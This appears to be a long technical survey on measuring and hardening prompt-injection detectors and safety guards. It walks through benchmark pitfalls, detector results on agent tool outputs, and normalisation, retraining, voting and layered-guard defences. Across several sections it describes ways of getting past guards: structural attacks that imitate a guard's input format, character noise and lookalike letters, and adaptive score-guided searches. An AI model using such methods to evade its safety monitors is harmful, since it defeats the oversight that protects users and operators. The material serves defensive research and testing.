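The sentence "Answer in French" is an ordinary request when a visitor types it to a museum's assistant, but an indirect injection when it appears in a review that the assistant is summarising. A guard that receives only the sentence has to give the same verdict both times, so it gets one of them wrong. On a test set that contains every sentence once in each role, its false negative rate and false positive rate would always add up to 100%, however well its developers trained it.

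An instruction in a tool result isn't always an attack either. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker, which returns advice such as "use active voice for clarity". That is an instruction, but it serves the user's purpose. *AlignSentinel* therefore compares each text with the instruction that has authority over it, which is the system prompt for a user's message and the user's request for a tool result. The text can contain an instruction that conflicts with the higher one, an instruction that agrees with it, or neither.

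Jia and colleagues report that several widely used test sets, including AgentDojo, lack instructions that agree with the task. Their own set of direct injections has conflicting, agreeing and neutral messages in a ratio of 7 to 3 to 10. A guard that flagged every message touching on the operator's rules, whether the user wanted to follow them or break them, would catch all the attacks but also flag 3 of every 13 benign messages, a false positive rate of 23%. On the same set without the agreeing messages, its false positive rate would be zero.

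The tester also has to decide whether the label marks an attempted injection or a successful one. LLMail-Inject is a public collection of attacks from a competition to hijack an email assistant. According to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), only 0.814% of the submissions in the competition's first phase succeeded completely. A detector of successful attacks could therefore be right on more than 99% of these submissions without flagging any.

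### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool results

Most published tests of injection detectors use prompts or documents, but an agent's guard mostly reads records, lists and confirmations that tools return. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors and two general-purpose language models on this kind of text. The text came from AgentDojo, which simulates agents handling tasks such as banking and travel, and τ-bench, which simulates agents serving customers of a shop and an airline.

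Both simulations supply the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned, which gave 339 benign outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from τ-bench. Liu then planted attacks in the underlying data, repeated the calls and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean one. Searching for the attack's wording would have missed some injected outputs, because AgentDojo changes the line breaks in long lines when it formats its output. The τ-bench attacks are in product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write.

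The table shows seven of the detectors and one of the language models. The columns for benign outputs use each detector's default threshold. The columns for injections use a threshold that flags 1% of benign outputs, so the two figures for a detector usually come from different thresholds.

| Detector | AgentDojo, benign flagged | AgentDojo, injections caught | τ-bench, benign flagged | τ-bench, injections caught |
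|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.6% | 69.4% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5% | 72.2% | 46.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 20.1% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 11.0% | 52.7% |
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 66.9% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | – | 55.3% | 5.4% | 78.3% |

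Horizon-Labs, a small classifier trained on agent-style text, did best in both simulations. It raised no false alarms in 339 outputs, but its true FPR could still be as high as 1.1% (95% Wilson interval). Prismor and Sheltron nearly swapped detection rates between the simulations, so a single rate for "agents" would have been badly wrong for either.

False alarms disrupt an agent's work more than the rate per output indicates, because one flagged output can stop a whole task. Wolf Defender wrongly flagged 3 of the 339 AgentDojo outputs (0.9%), but each came from a different task, so it would have stopped 3 of the 97 tasks (3.1%). Protect AI v2 would have stopped 69.1%.

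PIGuard's 2.1% is low because some benign outputs scored as high as the attacks. A message confirming a password change, for example, scored 1.00 although it contained no instruction. A threshold strict enough to pass such messages also passes nearly all the attacks. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught about three quarters of the injections but also flagged 20% of the benign outputs in the same set.

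Detection also depends on the injected task. AgentDojo's attacks are all explicit instructions to take an action, which probably suits Prompt Guard 2's narrow scope. Prompt Guard 2 caught only 10.4% of the instructions planted in BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and programming answers. The BIPIA attacks that are hardest to detect are instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, but its training data included BIPIA material. The next best detector, the first Prompt Guard, caught 39%, and no other approach in Liu's comparison caught more than 20%.

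Another group of BIPIA attacks changes how the model answers the user's own question, for example with an instruction to end a summary with the word "banana". Sheltron caught 87% of these attacks, while Qwen2.5-7B, the other general-purpose model that Liu used as a judge, caught 1%. Liu's prompt to Qwen2.5-7B was mainly about actions, so its wording may explain much of the failure.

Liu's detection rates are probably higher than an operator would get, because Liu set each threshold on the same benign outputs used for scoring and none of the attacks adapts to the detector.

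### What the tester has to fix

A detection rate holds for one configuration. The tester has to fix, and publish with the result:

- which text the guard sees, and in what format
- whether the guard knows where the text came from
- whether it knows the user's task
- how the application divides long documents
- which benign instructions the test includes

A test should first establish what text reaches the guard, since a guard cannot catch an injection in a retrieved document it never receives. The format of that text also matters. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same web pages in three formats: HTML, simplified text and an accessibility tree, which is the outline of a page that browsers supply to screen readers. The injection was present in all three. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of the attacks in its best single format, and 87.7% when a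 flag in any of the three counted. Counting any flag also adds false alarms, so a tester who combines formats has to measure the FPR of the combination.

Guards for agents may also see the agent's earlier steps. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that many guards flagged harmless tool calls when the history contained an injection. A test therefore needs cases where the agent encountered an injection, ignored it and continued the user's task. Blocking the next action in such a case is a false alarm.

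Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text. When Liu labelled tool results as tool results instead of "other", its FPR on AgentDojo dropped to 10.6%, from 28.6% with the generic label. On τ-bench the FPR was 85.6% with the generic label and only 4.4% with the correct one. The label mostly shifted the scores of benign and injected text together. At a fixed FPR of 1%, Sheltron caught fewer AgentDojo injections with the correct label than with the generic one (20.1% against 30.3%) and slightly more on τ-bench. The application has to supply the label, because an attacker who could write it would choose the most trusted source.

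Liu's results don't establish whether giving a guardrail the user's task helps it detect injections. It ought to, since the task determines which instructions conflict with it. Adding the task to Sheltron's input raised its FPR on τ-bench from 4.4% to 69.7%, but its developers don't document that use and may never have trained it on such input. The two general-purpose judges were given the task and caught between 54% and 78% of the injections at an FPR of 1%. Liu's main results don't include the same judges without the task, so we can't tell from them how much it helped.

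Long documents force a choice between cutting and splitting. If the application cuts the text at the guard's limit, an injection after that point is invisible. If it splits the text and flags the document when any part scores too high, false alarms accumulate as they do over the messages of a conversation. With an independent rate f on each of k parts, the rate for the whole document is

1 − (1 − f)^k

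A 10,000-token research paper fills about 20 segments of 512 tokens. At an FPR of 1% per segment, the guard would flag 18% of clean papers. To keep the rate per paper at 1%, the rate per segment would have to be about 0.05%. Liu followed each detector's documentation, splitting long inputs for Prompt Guard and Sheltron and truncating them for the others, so the comparison partly reflects how each detector handles length.

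The problem does not arise with short test items. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains test sets of papers, CVs, code changes and email threads that run from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. On its synthetic papers, simple attacks succeeded every time against MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to ignore injections. Attack success rates against the same model had been near zero on shorter benchmarks. This result concerns a protected model, not a guard, but it is a good reason to test guards on inputs as long as those they will process in use.

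The benign half of the test should contain instructions too. Chen and colleagues paired every attacked page with a copy that lacks only the injection, so ordinary instructions, such as button labels and help text, appear in both. On the HTML pages, GPT-6 Astra missed about 3.5% of the attacks and flagged 14.3% of the clean copies, while Claude Opus 5.5 missed about 20% and flagged 4.0%. (The miss rates are calculated from the published accuracy and false positive rate, using the fact that the set has equal numbers of attacked and clean pages.) Misses may be more common in real use, because most of the injections came from pages that a deployed detector or a list of text patterns had already picked out, and the team kept only those that three language models mostly agreed on.

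It also matters who wrote the benign instructions. Shire and Kim found that extra training on harmless prompts with suspicious wording removed false alarms on similar prompts, but most false alarms on prompts from outside sources remained. A tester who writes new benign prompts in the developer's style could therefore miss much of the over-blocking.

Whether an agent obeys an injection does not show whether the guard detected it. Chen and colleagues asked fifteen models to classify pages containing injected instructions and, separately, to carry out a user's task on them. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the classification test.

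### Text aimed at the guard

A guard that sees more context also reads more of the attacker's text. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a judge model called Jev on attacks that try to make a protected model reply "access granted". That reply is a failure only if the user did not give the right code, so Jev could not judge it from the reply alone. With the input added, Jev's F1 score at a threshold of 0.5 rose from 0.095 to 0.716, but its AUC fell by 0.038. The paper attributes the drop to the hostile text influencing the judge.

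Generative guards are exposed to injected instructions because they read their policy and the untrusted content in one stream of text. Llama Guard's developers warned in 2023 that it might be susceptible to prompt injection. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard separates the two more by putting the policy in the system message and the content in the user message, and OpenAI trained it to prioritize the system message. The model still processes both as one sequence of tokens, so the separation depends on what it has learned.

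OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test of that priority. The system message tells the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition is met, and the user tries to make it say so anyway. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Score on the hijacking test |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.639 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.512 |
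| gpt-oss-120b | 0.780 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 0.728 |

Both guards scored lower than the general-purpose models they came from, and OpenAI says it doesn't know why. OpenAI ran the test in a chat setting, which it advises against for these models, and the test included no policy or harmful content. A model might say a forbidden phrase in conversation and still classify a harmful request correctly, so the 0.512 is not a bypass rate.

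### Kanwat's measurements on five guards

Kanwat tested guards in their intended role and found that content imitating a guard's input format can divert the guard's judgement. He compared this structural attack with plain instructions to the guard, using 600 harmful items per guard, except for gpt-oss-safeguard, where he used 200 because he had to pay for each query. The rates below are bypass rates, and ShieldGemma's cover only a minority of the harmful items.

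| Guard | Items flagged clean | Strongest plain instruction | Structural attack fixed beforehand | Strongest of 52 structural attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 300 | 7.0% | 71.7% | 99.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 374 | 2.9% | 100% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 168 | 20.2% | 73.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 536 | 0.7% | 81.7% | 93.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 113 | 6.2% | 71.7% | 100% |

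Plain instructions cleared at most 7.0% of the flagged items on four guards and 20.2% on ShieldGemma, while the strongest structural attack cleared at least 93% on every guard. A tester who tried only sentences such as "ignore the text above" would have concluded that most of these guards were fairly safe. Based on OpenAI's chat score, a tester would have expected gpt-oss-safeguard 20B to fail against instructions about half the time. As a classifier, it failed against only 6.2% of Kanwat's instructions but against every use of the strongest structural attack.

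Kanwat pre-registered the study, writing down his predictions and methods before the test runs. He predicted that plain instructions would reach no more than 10% on any guard and that at least one structural attack would reach 70% or more on every guard. ShieldGemma's 20.2% contradicted the first prediction, and he reports it as refuted. Without a written prediction, an author could easily have presented 20.2% as roughly what he expected. Kanwat also lists his departures from the plan. He made some of them after seeing test results, but those concern a defence he trained, not the figures in the table.

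Pre-registration does not remove the advantage of choosing the strongest attack afterwards, because the prediction required only one of 52 attacks to succeed. The published intervals also treat the chosen attack as if it were the only one tested. Luck probably accounts for little of the result, though. Qwen3Guard's 93.4% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so picking the highest score among 52 similar attacks might add two or three points, far less than the difference between 0.7% and 93.4%.

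The choice matters more for what kind of attacker the figure describes. The last column assumes an attacker who already knows which attack works best on the guard in question, or who can try them all. On Llama Guard 3, 44 of the 52 attacks had a bypass rate above 50%, so nearly any of them would do. On Qwen3Guard only 8 did, and an attacker who picked one at random would usually do much worse than 93.4%. The column for the attack fixed beforehand is a better estimate for one informed attempt. But Kanwat had revised the Qwen3Guard version after trying it on separate development data, so 81.7% isn't the result of a first guess.

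The comparison with plain instructions is also uneven. That column shows the best result from only a few forms, while the structural attack is the best of 52. In an earlier experiment on Shieldstral, every plain form used the same sentence. Trying 52 differently worded instructions might well beat 7.0%. However, the gap remains large when the structural attack is the one Kanwat chose in advance.

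Some bypasses don't depend on imitation. In a control test, adding ordinary harmless text to flagged items made Llama Guard 3 stop flagging 41.2% of them, compared with 4.3% for Shieldstral. Without this control, a tester would attribute all of Llama Guard 3's failures to the structural attack, even though a large share might have occurred with any extra text. A second control should measure false alarms on harmless documents that have their own layout, such as forms, FAQs and chat logs. Shieldstral flagged 5.8% of 500 such documents.

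These measurements come from one author's preprint. Kanwat reported the attack to the vendors of all five guards in October 2026, and none had replied when he wrote the paper. He has released his code and data, so other researchers can check the rates. He measured success only at the guard and did not test retrieved documents, tool results or multi-turn conversations. The rates may therefore differ when hostile text reaches the guard through an agent's tools.

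## Hardening a guard

The easiest repair is to clean up the text before the guard reads it. If that isn't enough, a builder can retrain the guard on altered text, run it on several versions of each message, or add a second guard after it. Any of these changes can lower the miss rate simply by making the system flag more text, so each retest needs to include the benign controls as well as the attacks.

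### Normalising the text

Normalisation rewrites text into a standard character form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four such forms, based on two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent texts, such as the two ways of storing "é", are the same characters stored differently and should look identical. Compatibility equivalents, such as "5" and the superscript "⁵", are variants that may look different.

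The normalization form NFD splits accented letters into a base letter and its accents, then sorts the accents into a fixed order. NFC does the same, then recombines the letters and accents. NFKD and NFKC work like NFD and NFC respectively, but also replace compatibility variants, for example turning full-width letters into ordinary ones. NFKC therefore repairs more noise than NFC but also destroys more information.

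None of the four forms changes plain ASCII text (unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation), so they don't undo the replacement of letters with digits, one of the most effective changes in Hackett and colleagues' tests. They also leave zero-width characters in place and keep a Cyrillic "а" distinct from a Latin "a". Fixing these last two problems requires deleting invisible characters and mapping lookalikes to a single letter.

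| Harmless text | What repairs it | What the same step can damage |
|---|---|---|
| "café" with the accent stored separately | NFC | Nothing a reader would notice |
| "banana" in full-width letters | NFKC | "2⁵" becomes "25" |
| "banana" with an invisible character inside | Deleting invisible characters | Some emoji and Persian spellings |
| "banana" with a Cyrillic "а" | Mapping lookalikes | The Russian word "сор" (litter) becomes "cop" |
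| "bananna", "b4nana" or "b a n a n a" | None of these | – |
| "the long yellow fruit" | None of these | – |

The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC or NFKD blindly to arbitrary text. In a recipe, for example, either one turns "2¼ cups" into "21⁄4 cups". Deleting invisible characters has similar side effects. The astronaut emoji is a person and a rocket linked by an invisible joiner, and without the joiner it appears as two separate emoji. The Scottish flag depends on invisible tag characters, the same kind that Hackett and colleagues used to hide text, so deleting them turns the flag plain black. Persian uses an invisible character to keep parts of some words from joining. A rule that deletes these characters only where they have no legitimate use would be safer but harder to write.

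Lookalike characters are the riskiest to rewrite. A separate Unicode Consortium standard on security defines tests for whether two identifiers, such as usernames, are confusable. Software converts each identifier to a "skeleton" of standard shapes and compares the results. According to documentation on MetaCPAN, a library of Perl software, the skeleton is not intended for display, storage or transmission. A guard also has only one text to check, so a builder who feeds it skeletons is using the method for something other than comparison.

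In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the blogger paultendo makes the same point about the official lookalike table, which maps about 6,565 characters. The table and NFKC sometimes give different answers. This can happen with a character like the old long s (ſ), which looks like an "f" but which NFKC turns into an "s". Builders who use both steps therefore have to set the order in which they run. Mapping letters only inside words that mix alphabets would leave ordinary Russian unchanged, but it would miss a word written entirely in lookalikes.

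### One text for both models

The application should normalise a message once and send the result to both the guard and the protected model. This removes a message written in invisible characters from the model's input as well as the guard's.

Normalising separately in two places is also risky. The Unicode Consortium guarantees that later versions of the standard will normalise existing characters the same way, but software built on an older version may leave newer characters unchanged. Joining two normalised pieces of text can also produce an unnormalised whole, for example when the second begins with an accent that combines with the last letter of the first. The application therefore has to normalise after it assembles the message. Any filter that searches for particular symbols should run after that, since NFKC can turn a full-width bracket into an ordinary one.

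If the protected model receives the same normalized text as the guard, a question about "2¼ cups" reaches it as "21⁄4 cups". An operator who can't accept that can send the model the original and have the guard check both versions, flagging the message if it flags either. This doubles the guard's work and adds false alarms.

Converting text to lower case may be a reasonable exception. A randomly capitalised text then becomes the same string as its clean version, so the published results for HiveTraceGuard-Pro show that this step would cut its misses on such text from 13.6% to 4.6% and its false alarms from 19.3% to 3.3%. The protected model should still receive the original capitals, which matter in names and code.

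A tester can check a normaliser by running it on ordinary traffic in every language the service supports, counting the messages it changes, and having readers of those languages look at a sample. The tester can then run the noise tests with the normaliser on and off to see whether it repairs enough to justify the damage to ordinary messages.

### Training on noise

A guard has to be trained on misspellings, because text normalization doesn't correct them. Oblakov and colleagues used a program to add eight kinds of noise to copies of labelled examples, keeping the original labels. These copies make up 38,729 of HiveTraceGuard-Pro's 464,092 training examples, or 8%. Training on them doesn't slow the guard down in use, and the full training run took about five and a half hours on one A100 processor.

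The team altered both harmful and benign examples. If only the harmful ones had contained noise, the guard could have lowered its training error by flagging noise, and it would then have wrongly flagged benign users' noisy messages. The balance is good for requests. About 45% of the added ones, which include some synthetic jailbreaks, are harmful, against 42% of all requests in the training data. For replies the figures are 63% and 41%, which could teach the guard that an odd-looking reply is probably harmful. The published tests alter only requests, so they can't show whether it learned this.

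Leaving the replies clean doesn't seem to help. In an earlier comparison, the team removed noise from the replies but kept it in the requests. The resulting guard did worse on seven of the eight kinds of noisy benign text and caught no more of the noisy harmful requests.

The largest improvement came after the training noise was matched to the test noise and the data was rebalanced, when the share of wrong-layout requests missed fell from 67.5% to 12.5%. The experiment did not isolate the effect of either change, but it suggests that builders should compare the training and test noise programs character by character before blaming the model. When the noise matches, however, the test shows only how well the guard handles noise it was trained on. Testing with noise left out of training gives a better indication of what an attacker might find.

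The team trained on about 12,700 examples of three kinds of noise (zero-width characters, digits in place of letters, and phonetic spelling). The noise test includes none of the three, so it is unknown whether those examples helped.

Rebalancing the data mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. On wrong-layout text, it reduced false alarms but doubled the misses. Across all kinds of noise, the F1 score rose only from 0.849 to 0.852. Three training runs of the released recipe had a standard deviation of 0.011, so the change could easily be due to chance.

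Across six rounds of added data and one change of training objective, reducing either false alarms or misses repeatedly increased the other. One round aimed at over-blocking cut false alarms on OR-Bench-hard, a public set of harmless prompts that guards tend to flag, from 61% to 20%. It also raised misses on noisy harmful requests from 9.7% to 11.6%, and the team rejected it because its rule allowed no such increase. An operator whose users rarely attack might well have preferred the rejected version.

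All these experiments used a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A larger model might lower both errors with the same data, but the results don't show whether the model was too small or the data lacked suitable examples.

### Training against text aimed at the guard

Cleaning up characters or training the guard on typos would do little against Kanwat's structural attack, in which ordinary text imitates the guard's input format and the guard judges a harmless sentence instead of the request. Simple fixes also failed in his tests. Telling the guard in its policy to ignore instructions inside the content did not change the bypass rate. Escaping the untrusted text or fencing it off left the rate at 88% to 93%.

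A filter that flags anything resembling the guard's layout did better but raised many false alarms. It stopped every attack of the types used to build the training data but let through 23.2% of attacks of new types. The attacks it let through all had labels in languages that its pattern list doesn't cover. Together, the filter and the guard flagged 58.6% of harmless documents with a layout of their own, such as forms and chat logs, compared with 5.8% for the guard alone.

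Kanwat therefore retrained Shieldstral to score a text no lower than its most harmful part. He used the original guard as a teacher. If f₀ is the score the original guard gives to a text read by itself, c is the whole content and s₁ to sₙ are its parts, the score the new guard should learn is

target(c) = max(f₀(c), f₀(s₁), …, f₀(sₙ))

Suppose a policy forbids cake recipes, and the original guard scores a request for one at 0.98. An attacker adds imitation layout and a sentence about museum opening hours, which scores 0.01, and the score for the whole text drops to 0.02. The target for the whole text is 0.98, so the new guard learns that the addition should make no difference. Including f₀(c) preserves the guard's ability to catch text that is harmful only as a whole. The boundaries between the parts are available during training because the program built the attacks. In use, the trained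 guard processes the text in one pass without splitting it.

The training data contained 5,000 harmful and benign items, each appearing once in clean form and twice in altered form, with most alterations made by attacks. It also included 1,250 harmless documents with their own layout, to stop the guard from treating layout as a sign of harm.

| Version of Shieldstral | Bypass rate | Clean harmful items caught | Clean benign items flagged | Harmless text with a harmful ending flagged |
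|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.0% | 47.1% | 5.9% | 100% |
| Original plus layout filter | 23.2% | 47.9% | 5.9% | 100% |
| Trained on the most harmful part | 0.8–1.6% | 46.4–46.7% | 5.2–5.3% | 100% |
| Trained on the original item's score | 2.1% | 47.4% | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| Trained on harmful/benign labels | 0.9–1.1% (different test) | 83.3–84.6% | 12.6–14.9% | 8.0–8.6% |

The ranges cover two training runs. The bypass rates in the first four rows come from attack types, harmless sentences and imitation questions that Kanwat kept out of training.

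The last column shows why Kanwat chose the maximum. A guard trained only to repeat its score for the original item can learn to ignore everything after the imitation layout. It then resists the attack it was trained on but misses harmful text placed at the end, which the original guard always caught. Judged by bypass rate alone, that guard is nearly as good as Kanwat's. Kanwat's guard flagged 95.5% to 98.7% of texts whose harmful endings were new to it.

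Training on plain harmful/benign labels produced a guard that caught far more harmful text when the text was clean, because it learned from the correct answers instead of copying the original guard's scores. Its bypass rate comes from a test that reused sentences and questions from the training data. Kanwat's preferred version had a bypass rate of 1.2% to 2.0% on that test. The label-trained guard also flagged more than twice as many benign items. Its AUC was higher, at about 0.92 against 0.80, but Kanwat didn't save the scores needed to compare the two guards' false alarms at thresholds where both catch the same share of harmful items. The missed endings are the stronger reason to prefer his version.

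The defence only protects detections that the guard already makes, and Shieldstral missed over half the harmful items even without an attack. Assuming it still misses those items under attack, the defence cut its miss rate under attack from about 88% to about 54%, which is a large improvement but still leaves a weak filter.

Ordinary detection got slightly worse. AUC fell from 0.810 to between 0.802 and 0.803, and to 0.800 in a version that also surrounded the content with special tokens no user can type. Kanwat had set limits in advance on how much worse the guard could get. The measured changes in the version with special tokens stayed within those limits, but their 95% intervals did not, so a larger loss remains possible. The tokens added little in these tests. The bypass rate with tokens was 76.8% without training and 0.9% with it.

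The same training increased false positives more in other guards. It cut Llama Guard 3 1B's bypass rate from 82.0% to 2.5% on the test with reused sentences, but the guard then flagged 22.5% of harmless texts containing harmless imitation layout, up from 2.4%. Kanwat doesn't know why. Nearly all the training attacks, and every attack in the bypass figures above, put the imitation after the request. A search guided by the trained guard's scores still got past it on most items.

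### Voting over altered copies

Two methods from 2023 use repetition instead of retraining. One of them, SmoothLLM, was designed to counter attacks that append an optimised string of characters to a prompt. According to *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), SmoothLLM randomly alters several copies of the prompt, collects the protected model's response to each, and uses the responses as votes on whether the original prompt was safe. Optimised strings tend to be fragile, so changing a few characters may disable the attack while leaving the request readable.

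Suppose each altered copy has a probability α of disabling the attack. The chance that most of N copies do so, with N odd, is

the sum, for t from (N + 1)/2 to N, of C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With five copies and α = 0.8, the vote succeeds 94% of the time. With α = 0.4 it succeeds only 32% of the time, which is worse than relying on one copy. SmoothLLM's guarantee has this form and assumes that the attack fails once a certain number of its characters change. The defender has to assume this about an attack nobody has seen yet. A jailbreak built on a fictional story has no fragile string to break, so the guarantee says nothing useful about it.

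Random typos can also weaken a model's refusals, as in David and colleagues' example, and make some guards flag safe prompts, as Bassani and Sanchez found. A builder who lets a guard vote on altered copies would have to measure that guard's α and false alarms at the chosen noise level.

Erase-and-check has a firmer guarantee against attacks that append at most d tokens to a harmful request. It removes up to d tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, runs a safety classifier on the full prompt and each shortened version, and flags the prompt if the classifier flags any of them. One of these versions is the harmful request without the added tokens, so if the classifier flags that request, erase-and-check also flags the attacked prompt, whatever the added tokens are.

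The guarantee covers only text added to an intact request, up to the chosen length. An attacker who replaces letters or paraphrases the request leaves no clean version to recover. In principle, the method would stop the appended form of Kanwat's attack wherever the guard flags the plain request. His format-specific additions are 110 to 210 characters long for most guards, which would require dozens of checks per message, and about 1,350 characters long for Qwen3Guard, which would require hundreds.

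The number of checks grows much faster if the added tokens can be anywhere in the prompt. Removing every possible combination of up to three tokens from a 30-token prompt takes 4,526 checks, counting the original. More checks also make a benign message more likely to be flagged. If each check had a 1% FPR and errors were independent, allowing for 20 appended tokens would give an overall FPR of 19%. The real rate would probably be lower because versions of the same message resemble each other, but measuring it requires a test on benign messages.

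### Adding a second guard

An input guard and an output guard read different texts, so one may catch what the other misses. If m₁ is the input guard's miss rate, the share of attacks that pass both is

m₁ × (the output guard's miss rate on attacks that the input guard missed)

The share of harmful exchanges that both guards miss equals the product of their separate miss rates only if their errors are independent. Suppose the input guard misses 100 of 1,000 harmful exchanges and the output guard, tested alone, misses 200. With independent errors, 20 would pass both. But if the same unusual wording confuses both guards, the output guard might miss 80 of the 100, and the system would let through 8% of harmful exchanges instead of 2%.

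*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that checks both inputs and outputs. The input check compares each prompt with stored jailbreaks, then with written summaries of known attack strategies. The output check compares the reply with stored harmful replies. The table covers jailbreaks that had made ChatGLM3-6B, an older model with weak safety training, respond unsafely. The last column shows results for a separate set of 1,000 harmless prompts.

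| System | Missed at input | Of those, caught at output | Missed by both | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 35.2% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 54.5% | 2.2% |

GuardrailAgent's output check lowered the miss rate by only about two percentage points. The two checks may share a blind spot, because both rely on collections of known jailbreaks, or the output check may be weak on all replies. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, because they cover the output check's catch rate only on prompts that the input check missed. A tester can turn off blocking at the input, run the output check on every reply, and compare its miss rate on attacks that the input check caught with its miss rate on attacks that the input check missed. If the second rate is much higher, the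 two checks tend to miss the same attacks.

The output check also helps train the input check. When it catches an attack that the input check missed, the system stores the prompt for future comparisons. When the store started empty, the input detection rate rose to 80% after about 90 attacks. This worked best on attacks with fixed templates and less well on attacks that a language model keeps rewording. An established system learns more slowly, since the output check caught fewer than one in six of the missed attacks in the table. A false alarm at the output could presumably add a harmless prompt to the store and cause more false alarms on similar prompts.

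When either of two guards can block a message, their false alarms combine. If each wrongly flags 2% of harmless exchanges, the pair flags between 2% and 4%, or 3.96% if their errors are independent. Requiring both to agree before blocking reduces false alarms but lets through anything that either guard misses. The FPRs in the table probably understate the rates on real traffic, because the harmless prompts were written by a language model that was told to make them safe. Llama Guard 4, for instance, flagged 7% of the clean benign requests in the Russian test.

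The delay a guard adds depends mostly on its type. GuardrailAgent's input check takes an average of 6.8 seconds and its output check another 3.6, mainly because each calls an outside language model several times. Chang and colleagues estimate that the two checks together cost about $0.009 per query. Harmless messages nearly always go through both, so ordinary users wait the full 10.4 seconds, and 100,000 turns would cost roughly $900. Running HiveTraceGuard-Pro twice, at its median of 14.3 milliseconds per pass, would add about 29 milliseconds. The differences in hardware and serving arrangements are too small to explain a gap of several hundred times.

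An output check also delays the first word the user sees, unless the application shows parts of the reply before the guard has checked the whole reply. An input check can run while the protected model is generating its reply, which hides the delay but wastes computation on blocked requests.

Each added guard is one more component that can stop working. Oblakov and colleagues note that when a guard is unavailable, the application must either let all traffic through or block it all. If two guards are each down 0.1% of the time, at different times, an application that blocks traffic whenever either is down will block users 0.2% of the time. An application that lets traffic through will keep running, protected only by the remaining guard.

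## Testing against an attacker who adapts

After retraining, Kanwat's guard let through about 1% of attacks whose types and wording he had kept out of training. But when an attacker could see the guard's scores and call it up to 300 times per request, 47 of 50 requests got through. These results are compatible because a fixed list of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, which the tester chose without knowing how this guard would respond. An attacker whose first attempt fails can change it and try again.

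Results on one list of attacks also predict little about results on another. In tests by Hackett and colleagues, Meta's first Prompt Guard missed 70% of injections with character noise, while Protect AI v2 missed 20%. When the attacks instead changed the words that most affected the detector's verdict, Prompt Guard missed 3% and Protect AI v2 missed 68%. A tester with only one of these lists would have picked a different detector depending on which list it was.

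### What the attacker learns from each attempt

| Access | What an attempt reveals | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | Nothing | Someone plants an instruction in a web page and never learns what the guard did |
| Verdict only | Whether the guard flagged the text | A hosted guard that returns only a label, such as Azure Prompt Shield |
| Score | How close the text came to the threshold | A guard that returns a confidence score |
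| Full weights | How each small change to the text would move the score | A guard that anyone can download |

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, define the last three levels in much the same way.

Attackers can sometimes get feedback without using the live service. Hackett and colleagues assume that an attacker can learn from documentation which open model a service uses and download a copy. An operator who runs Llama Guard 3 8B should therefore test it against an attacker who has the weights, even if the service hides the model's scores.

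An attacker who sees only a guardrail's verdicts can still get past it. Bassani and Sanchez put 100 harmful requests into each of 84 jailbreak templates, and Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 10% of the resulting prompts. Yet every request got through in at least one template, so an attacker who tried the templates in turn would have succeeded within 84 attempts. This was true of nine of the 15 models tested. The other six let through at most 8% of the requests this way, but they flagged between 22% and 89% of safe requests in the same templates.

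### What the tester has to state

A published result should give the number of queries per request as well as the level of access. Kanwat allowed 300 queries. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG, a standard method for optimising a string of tokens, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to produce a 20-token string.

If a search stops at its first success, the tester can also report how many queries it took, which is more informative than a success rate alone. If the search runs out of queries, the tester knows only that the guard withstood that many. After 300 failed queries, for example, the tester can accurately describe the request as "not bypassed in 300 queries", but not as "safe".

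The tester should also report whether the attacker knew how the defence worked. MELON, a defence for agents, runs the agent a second time with a neutral task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON attributes them to an injection. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with an automated search, which succeeded 76% of the time when it was given no information about the second run and 95% of the time when it was told about it.

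Another test condition is whether the defence keeps a record of failed attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presents a benchmark in which the attacker learns from each response but the defender treats every message as new. A service that suspended users after 20 flagged messages would cut short a 300-query search, unless the attacker could run the search on a downloaded copy.

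### Changing the words that matter

Hackett and colleagues used eight methods that estimate which words most affect a detector's classification, then replace or misspell those words. The table gives each detector's average miss rate across the eight methods.

| Detector | Injections, words changed | Jailbreaks, words changed | Jailbreaks, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | – | 65.22% | 12.83% |
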